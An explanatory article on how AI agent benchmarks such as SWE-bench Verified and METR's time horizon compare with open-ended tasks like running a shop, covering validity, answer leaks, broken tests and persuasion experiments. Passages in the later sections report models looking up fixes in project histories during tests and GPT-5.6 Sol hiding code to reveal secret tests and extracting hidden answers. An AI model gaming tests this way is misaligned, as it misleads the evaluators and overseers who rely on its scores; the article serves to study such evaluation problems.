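# Benchmarks and open-ended real-world tasks as measures of what AI agents can do

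## What a benchmark is and what makes a task open-ended

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Developers and researchers mostly compare agents using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every agent attempts under the same conditions, scored by a fixed rule. Much paid work is hard to turn into fixed tasks with automatic scoring, because someone who runs a business or finishes a project for a client has to persuade people, make decisions with incomplete information, and fix things that go wrong. Decisions about funding, regulation and safety increasingly rest on benchmark scores (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*), so it matters how well those scores reflect ability at such open-ended work.

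An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. An evaluation of an agent therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI rebuilt the scaffold, environments and effort limits it uses for one coding benchmark and reran key models. The same models then scored significantly higher, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

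### One bug, taken apart

SWE-bench Verified is a convenient benchmark to examine because most developers of large models reported a score on it for a year and a half. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set and kept 500. Each problem is a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects.

Take a complaint about Django, a framework for building websites. Django has a rule for which characters a username may contain, and somebody noticed that the rule lets through a name that ends in an invisible line break. That is the task. The agent receives the complaint and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. (The human fix swapped one symbol in a search pattern, `$`, for a stricter one, `\Z`.)

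The agent works in an environment, here a bare Linux container (an isolated software system) without network access. Epoch AI also removes the project's history after the date of the complaint, because it contains the human fix. The agent has a budget of 2 million tokens (chunks of text about the size of a short word) for new reading and writing, plus 20 million for rereading the conversation. If it exceeds the budget, it has to submit whatever it has.

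The grader is whatever decides whether the result is good. In SWE-bench Verified, it is a program that runs two sets of tests, and no person reads the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes both sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, so they catch fixes that break something else. The agent never sees the tests, and it succeeds only if all of them pass.

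The last part of a benchmark is the aggregate score, the share of tasks that the agent passes. A one-symbol fix counts as much as a change across several files. Epoch AI counts 484 of the 500 tasks, because 16 do not run reliably on its machines. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 484)), so a ten-point gap between two agents is very unlikely to be luck.

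An agent's results vary from run to run, though, so there is more than one way to measure its success. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in three tries 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³), but all three times only 42% of the time (0.75³). Anthropic calls the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, and recommends pass^k where consistency is essential.

All of this depends on a precise task description. Anthropic's rule is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a result, and that the description should make clear everything the grader checks. OpenAI and Epoch AI have both since withdrawn their support for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI because of faulty tests and leaked answers, but its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, grades in the same way. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3%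 to 80.3% in eight months.

### Three months in a shop

Suppose an agent gets a small shop in an office building, $5,000, an email account and a list of suppliers, and is told to make as much profit as it can in three months. This task is open-ended because there are many ways to reach the goal, conditions change along the way, and nobody can write an answer key in advance. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs have tried something similar with real shops.

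The agent running the shop might sell cheap snacks in volume, sell good coffee to a few people, or take orders before buying the stock. A bug can also have several fixes, but every acceptable fix must pass the same tests, and the shop has no such tests. A fixed grader can misjudge an answer even when a task allows only a little freedom. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

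In an open-ended task such as running a shop, other people react to what the agent does, which doesn't happen when the agent only writes Python code. A supplier who notices that the agent accepts every first quote will quote higher next time, and some customers will test whether a sad story gets them a discount. Two agents that start with the same shop will therefore soon face different conditions.

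An open-ended task can also lack information the agent needs. The complaint and the code contain, at least in principle, everything needed to fix the bug, but no file contains next week's demand for iced tea. The agent can guess or place a small trial order to find out, and it has to decide how much to spend on finding out.

The shop also has only one bank account, so mistakes carry over from one day to the next. A foolish bulk order on day 12 still ties up cash and shelf space on day 40. Each bug, by contrast, starts in a fresh container, so a disaster on task 12 doesn't affect task 13. An agent with a 99% chance each day of avoiding a ruinous mistake has about a 40% chance of getting through 90 days without one (0.99⁹⁰). This calculation assumes that the days are independent and that the agent can never repair a mistake, though a good shopkeeper would repair some.

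Success at an open-ended task also takes longer to judge. Tests show whether a bug is fixed as soon as they finish running, but the shop's final balance is known only after three months, and it reflects luck (a heatwave, a fortnight when the office is empty) as well as skill. Early results can mislead, because a shop that sells everything at half price can have high sales in its first week while losing money. A margin of error can be calculated from results on 484 bugs, but not from a single balance.

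Much of the difficulty here lies in persuasion, judgement under uncertainty and recovery, which fixing the bug barely requires. Persuasion means getting other people to believe or do something they otherwise would not have, when they are free to refuse. Judgement under uncertainty means choosing well without the facts that would settle the choice, which includes knowing how unsure to be. Recovery means returning to useful work after an error, a loss or a change in conditions. An agent that fixes bugs needs some judgement, and some recovery when its first patch fails, but it has nobody to persuade.

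### Suleyman's million and Newman's list

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, proposed measuring machines by roughly this kind of task. In his "modern Turing test", as reported in Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million by devising an original product, drawing up an e-commerce plan, finding manufacturers and putting the item on sale. In the older test, which Alan Turing described in 1950, a person tries to tell a machine from a human in a typed conversation. Suleyman objected that this shows nothing about whether a system can plan. He expected a machine to pass his new test within two years. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* sets the target at $1 million of profit rather than a total of $1 million, and reports that Suleyman called the quality he wanted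 to measure "artificial capable intelligence".

The test is appealing because its result is a single bank balance that nobody has to argue about. But it is rather loosely specified. Fortune's account mentions no deadline, no limit on human help and no figure for how often human founders manage the same thing. A tenfold target also rewards gambling. An agent that staked all its money on one fair bet at nine to one would reach the million one time in ten without any business sense, and a sufficiently reckless product launch is similar to that bet. A single pass would show that the feat is possible, but showing that an agent is good at it would take many runs.

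Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, later a co-author of Kapoor's, came at the matter from the other side in 2025. In Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* he complained that benchmarks measure what is easy to measure, and that nobody in AI had bothered to describe what people do all day. Suleyman's test was his first example. To build a successful business, on Newman's list, takes:

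- judgement: picking a good idea that rivals do not already have, knowing when to stay the course and when to change it, deciding where money and attention go;
- hiring: interviewing candidates and choosing the one who fits the job;
- not getting cheated, which may be harder once people find out that they are dealing with an AI;
- long-term context: keeping track of everything that has happened, learning from it, and juggling activities that run on different timelines.

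Newman believed that the AIs of early 2025 would struggle with all of it. The people he had consulted, from AI labs, universities and companies, expected learning and memory to be among the last gaps to close. These views came from a dinner conversation, not measurement, and the group left open whether a better prompt or scaffold might deal with some of the items.

A mathematician objected in the comments that proving a major conjecture also takes judgement, memory and insight. That seems right, so the big difference between proving a hard theorem and running a shop may lie more in how the results are checked than in the talent required. Experts can verify a finished proof without having found it themselves, but somebody has to run a business to verify its plan.

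### What a score is a score of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes its definition of the term from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who in 1955 tied the idea to attributes that nobody can measure directly. The paper contrasts AI benchmarks, which measure abstract qualities only indirectly, with a ruler, whose validity is not in doubt because length has an agreed measure.

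The bug-fixing score means that the agent passed the tests on 80% of 484 bugs. Concluding from this that the agent can fix bugs takes some inference, and concluding that it is a good software engineer takes much more. The score doesn't support the claim that the agent could run a software company.

There are ways to check how far a benchmark score supports claims about a broader ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists content validity, which is whether a test covers the whole ability or only the easily measured part, and criterion validity, which is whether scores agree with some outside standard, such as how agents perform once deployed. A set of bugs lacks content validity as a test of running a software company because it includes no clients, payroll or competitors.

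*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% came with a justification for being a valid measure of something important. Psychologists use a stronger check than argument. They test whether scores on tests of the same ability agree more closely than scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It has to compare groups of benchmarks because few, if any, individual benchmarks have been validated well enough to serve as a reference.

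Part of the trouble is that the abilities themselves lack definitions. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers showed how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. They had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for a machine, or whether machines can reason at all.

### From single questions to open-world evaluations

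One response is to make the test look more like the work. Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluations along a range with five levels:

1. **Single questions.** MMLU and GPQA are large sets of exam-style questions. They cover a lot of knowledge cheaply, but the best models have nearly exhausted them, and an essay version by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues adds that users rarely put multiple-choice questions to a model.
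2. **Open-ended chat.** WildBench, for example, collects requests from real users. It captures more nuance, though only in short exchanges.
3. **Agent benchmarks that record only the outcome.** SWE-bench belongs here, as does WebArena, in which agents operate websites. The grader registers whether the agent finished the task and nothing about how.
4. **Agent benchmarks with log analysis.** Researchers also read the logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent did, and find errors and cheating there. METR, which measures how long a task agents can complete, works this way. The tasks still come ready-made and run in a sandbox, a closed environment like the container above.
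5. **Open-world evaluations.** An agent attempts a long, realistic task once or a few times, usually in a live setting, and people judge the attempt mainly by reading the logs closely.

A task can change level when the grader changes. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments, resembles an open-world evaluation when expert reviewers grade the work. It is much closer to an outcome-only benchmark when another model grades the work, as in most published results.

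To tell open-world evaluations from the rest, Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions. The bug and the shop sit at opposite ends of each.

| Dimension | Bug-fixing benchmark | Shop for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: live setting or sandbox | Sealed container | Real customers and suppliers |
| Complexity and duration | One self-contained repair | Months of steps that depend on each other |
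| Number of tasks | 484 | One |
| Human intervention during the run | None | Allowed for obstacles beside the point, such as an identity check |
| Method of evaluation | Share of tasks passed | Close reading of the logs |

No single criterion decides whether a task is open-ended. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of agents write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions) for about $20,000. Although the agents worked in a sandbox, Kapoor and colleagues count the project as an open-world evaluation because it was one enormous task, involved some human help, and was judged qualitatively.

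Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations, at the far end of the range, have their own weaknesses. Other groups can hardly repeat a run exactly. Two runs of the same agent may differ by more than two different agents do, so the results cannot rank models. Human help makes it unclear what the agent did itself, and because the internet keeps changing, the same evaluation a year later is a different test. They defend these evaluations as a way to show what an agent can do at its best, and so to give early warning of abilities that may soon be common, while benchmarks are still used to measure averages. That is a fair answer for a regulator who wants to know whether any agent can do a task yet, but one good run is weak evidence for a shop owner who wants to know what will happen on an ordinary attempt.

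## Why benchmark scores and performance on real work come apart

A benchmark can mislead even when all its tasks and tests are sound, because its designers pick tasks that a program can grade. Real jobs include such tasks too, but in different proportions.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of well-specified tasks and 20% of open-ended ones (all figures in this example are invented). On a benchmark where 90% of tasks are well-specified, it scores 74% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20). In a job where only 40% are, it succeeds 44% of the time (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20). If the developer then raises the agent's success on well-specified tasks to 95%, while its success on open-ended ones stays at 20%, the benchmark score rises 13.5 points to 87.5% and success on the job rises 6 points to 50%.

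Treating a job as a set of separate tasks overstates what the agent can do, because later tasks depend on earlier ones. In the shop, the agent has to decide what to sell before it can order stock and set prices. If it gets that decision right only 20% of the time, good bookkeeping won't make up for the wrong choices in the other 80%.

### Practice, leaks and looking up the answer

Developers can also train a model on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed, so developers need tasks and a way to check them, just as they would for a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a platform for this kind of training. Even if the test tasks stay secret, the training tasks may closely resemble them.

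A model trained on thousands of bugs may really be better at fixing bugs, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would do work for which nobody has built a training set. Optimizing for the score can even do harm. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that always guesses, which raises its accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting doctors' decisions.

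Sometimes the model has already seen the answers. Many developers train on public code, including the projects that SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns to see what they remembered. Given only the ID of the Django username task described above, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the complaint and the human fix, including the stricter symbol. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the problem description for at least some tasks.

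OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI did not estimate how many points such leaks add to a score.

An agent with tools can also find the answer during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes its own coding model, measured this in June 2026. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions, and that its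 score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% once Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. If these figures are right, the agent had looked up fixes for tasks worth about 55 points but lost only 14 points under the restrictions, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks anyway.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

A grader can also accept work that nobody would use. Tests don't measure whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions, but these also matter to maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project. METR (2026) had maintainers judge patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written for the benchmark.

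METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers chose whether to merge each patch or request changes, and gave a reason. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged to fix the bugs, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

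The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even a patch that was accepted once has a fair chance of being rejected on a second review. To allow for this, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were still 24.2 percentage points lower on average than the test scores (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap between acceptance rates and test scores was 34.9 points.

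Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that satisfied both the tests and the maintainers barely changed, but many failures were now due only to code quality rather than failed tests.

The study measured first drafts, because the agents didn't get comments and a chance to revise, as a human developer usually does. METR says that better prompting could probably fix many of the remaining problems, and does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. METR helped the agents by telling maintainers not to penalise patches for lacking new tests. However, maintainers who recognised an old human patch might have been more likely to accept it, which would raise the human baseline and make the agents look worse by comparison.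 The newest model tested dates from late 2025, so current agents may do better. The result is still a good reason not to read a 60% score as 60% of bugs fixed with no further work.

### Clean environments

Test environments differ from workplaces in ways that better graders would not fix. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists several such differences for METR's own tasks. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, there are no other agents to compete or coordinate with, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few tasks.

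These conditions hide some bad habits. In one task, Kwa and colleagues told agents that a file on the machine explained how to use an interface. Even agents that went on to succeed typically started by guessing the commands, and opened the file only after an error message. A wrong guess did almost no harm there, but an agent that guesses a supplier's minimum order may end up with 400 cans of a drink it can't sell.

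### Why scores can be too low

Benchmark scores can also understate what agents can do, because designers have to run hundreds of tasks on every new model and so keep budgets small. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000, and at that price a single pass through the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified would cost $10 million. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of their agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human engineer would have charged at $143.61 an hour. An employer could spend several times more on each task and still save money, and agents might then complete some of the tasks they had failed.

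Other failures have little to do with the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that run into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out), hit a limit on how many requests they may send, or get stuck on a button that doesn't work properly. A human coworker could clear most of these obstacles in a minute, but a benchmark with hundreds of tasks has nobody there to help, so the grader records a failure. The score is then too low for an agent that will work alongside people, but not for one that has to run a website unattended, since dealing with the CAPTCHA is part of that job.

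Some benchmarks also start out harder than ordinary work. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, excludes problems that the best models could solve when it was made. Kwa and colleagues point out that this kind of selection makes models look weaker relative to people than they are.

### Two audits of broken tasks

Some tasks are so badly built that a correct solution fails. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

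- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the complaint never mentioned. One complaint asked a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, so a fix that gives the function any other name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One human patch had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The agent sees a description of one of them, and the tests cover all three.
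- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws in the benchmark could account for most of the best agent's failures. Leaks make this worse, because an agent that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes while one that reasons correctly from the complaint fails.

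OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and retracted the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, which classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this human review classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

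Some of those broken tasks must be passable, because the best models score 80.3%, and no agent could score above 70% without cheating if all of them were impossible. A few are too easy because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI investigators in 4.1%. The first audit was unlikely to find many such tasks because it covered only problems that o3 had trouble with.

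METR's merge study and the first audit measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. They were judging particular patches, whereas OpenAI checked whether the tests would reject some correct solution. An agent can write a bad patch for a problem whose tests are also bad. METR's sample was also small, and OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing.

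### METR's time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. METR's time horizon is meant to address these problems. It measures the length of tasks an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. It has become one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress.

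METR first pays software engineers and other specialists to do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero and p is 50%. With a two-hour horizon and an illustrative β of 0.6 for each doubling of length, an agent has an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour one. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

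A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

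Human completion times depend on who does the work. One small repair to METR's own code took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Across the repairs that Kwa and colleagues timed, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. METR bases its task lengths on the times of people new to a project, so an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do work that takes an experienced employee a day.

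Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

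### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much agents' scores benefit from tasks being cleaner than real work. They rated their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation was novel, whether a resource could run out and whether the agent had to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these factors, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

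Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is decent evidence that agents weren't improving only on tidy problems. However, even the messier half was fairly tidy, so the data can't show what happens on tasks with 12 of the 16 messiness factors, which are closer to running a shop.

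The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects time horizons across all such work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Where the tasks run out

METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. METR calls any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates of shorter horizons also depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR enlarged the set and changed its testing software in January, its estimates for the same models changed. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11% (METR, 2026).

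The shortage of long tasks became a serious problem in June, when METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the agent put hidden code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

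| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The spread is so wide because only a handful of long tasks determine where a strong agent's curve crosses 50%. If cheating on those tasks counts as failure, the curve crosses 50% at around 11 hours. If it counts as success, so few failures remain that the curve doesn't cross 50% until about nine times the length of the longest task. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit in that row is more than five years of full-time work.

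METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Its usual rule makes sense for an employer who would reject work done that way, but it may understate the agent's ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting an exploit as success treats breaking the test as engineering. The rate of cheating can also change with the wording of the instructions. By the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. METR also concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

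METR last published a time horizon on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, describe the chart as having ended with that model.

### What a flawed test can still show

Despite these faults, benchmarks have advantages that a shop or a client's project lacks. Every agent gets the same tasks, so two groups can compare results, and anybody who doubts a score can rerun the test. A METR evaluation of about 1,000 runs takes one to two weeks, including the checks for cheating, whereas one trial of the shop takes three months. Kapoor and colleagues, who want more open-world evaluations, cite the statistician David Donoho's view that shared targets like these were the "secret sauce" of fifty years of progress in machine learning.

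A benchmark can also misstate the level of an ability but correctly measure how fast it is growing. If it overstates every agent's score by 20 points, the ranking and the trend stay the same. The trend matters much more for forecasts, as a projection by Kwa and colleagues shows. They started from o1, a 2024 model with a 39-minute horizon, assumed that the horizon doubles every 218 days, and projected a one-month horizon in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, whereas if each doubling took twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

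There is some evidence that METR's trend is real in this sense. *Measuring AI Ability* covered models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that such a clear trend across very different tasks suggests that METR is measuring something real. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it into hours, and after rescaling their estimates, they got almost exactly METR's original curve. So the chart seems to track ability on these tasks fairly well, even if its unit is doubtful.

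This defence works only if the error is about the same for every agent and stable over time. The invented agent above scores 74% on the benchmark and 44% on the job. A rival that succeeds on 70% of well-specified tasks and 50% of open-ended ones would score 68% on the benchmark and 58% on the job, so the benchmark would rank the agent that is worse at the job higher. The error also differs between real models. In the merge study, GPT-5's patches had clearly worse code quality than those of Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheats more than its predecessors.

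Errors can also grow as a benchmark ages. METR's maintainers accepted more patches from newer models, but their acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR calls this weak evidence, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. OpenAI made a stronger claim when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, on which the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. A two-point lead at 80% could easily come from leaked answers or luck, whereas a 20-point gap between two early models probably reflected a real difference in bug-fixing ability.

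## Testing persuasion

The result of persuasion is what another person believes or does, so a program that checks only the agent's output can't determine whether it worked. For example, a well-written sales email may sell nothing. Like other open-ended tasks, persuasion has no answer key, and people adapt to what the agent does. Researchers can't reset a supplier who has already heard an agent's pitch the way they can rebuild the Django username bug in a fresh container for every agent. Some requests, such as asking to pay 30 days after delivery, also depend on trust that takes many dealings to build.

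In a benchmark, agents could read a set of sales conversations and pick the reply that worked best. This would test what they know about persuasion, but not how well they can persuade someone.

Persuasion also involves several abilities that need separate tests, because an agent can have one without the others. The simplest is changing somebody's mind in a single conversation. Another is bargaining, where both sides want something, either can walk away, and a deal struck today affects the terms on offer next time. An agent also has to resist other people's persuasion, and customers have talked agents running real shops into losses. An agent that argues very well for a new coffee may still give it away to anyone who tells it a sad story.

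### Simulated customers

A benchmark can include another person if a second AI model plays the part. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this in customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The simulated customer gets written instructions about what it wants and messages the agent. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and has to follow the company's policy, which sometimes means refusing a request. At the end, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's replies for any information the customer needed (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*).

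τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of them, and its chance of completing a retail task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. The agent has to guide the customer through a repair instead of doing everything itself.

With simulated customers, researchers can run thousands of conversations cheaply, give every agent the same customers and repeat the test. But the tasks involve little persuasion. The customer already wants the refund or the new flight, so the agent mainly has to get the facts from them and follow the policy.

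Simulated customers also behave differently from real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers, using the same agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. This made the tasks easier, and the agent succeeded more often than it did with people.

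Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely a simulated customer matches real ones into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated customer scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers can both underestimate and overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many times GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% of attempts at those where it had succeeded three times out of five. Luck may explain part of the underestimate, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about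 a third of the time (0.8⁵).

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of tasks) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer does not show such differences. The score also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the same agent's score on the full set of retail tasks went from 67.0% to 75.9%.

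These problems would be worse in a test of persuasion. A more agreeable simulated customer is easier to sell to, so a high score might show only that the agent can persuade an agreeable model. A simulation can still expose an agent that fails even with an easy customer, but testing whether an agent can persuade people requires human participants.

### Random assignment

Suppose a charity finds that 13% of the visitors who chatted with its agent donated, compared with 10% of those who didn't. The agent may have persuaded some of them, or the people who chose to chat may have been more generous to begin with. Randomly assigning visitors to the agent or a control group separates these explanations. The control group might talk to a human fundraiser or chat about something unrelated. Apart from the conversation, the groups then differ only by chance, so the difference in donations estimates the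 agent's effect.

The groups have to be large enough for a real effect to stand out from luck. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, which they call 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who donate in the two groups, each group needs about this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

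The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise in the share of people who donate from 10% to 13%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 people per group. A rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 per group. Measuring how much people give, or how strongly they agree, usually takes fewer people than measuring a yes-or-no result, because each person supplies more information.

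The shop in the office building might have enough customers for such a test if it ran long enough. But it has only a handful of suppliers, too few for random assignment to show whether an agent gets slightly better terms than a human shopkeeper would.

### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used random assignment to compare AI models with unusually persuasive people. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward.

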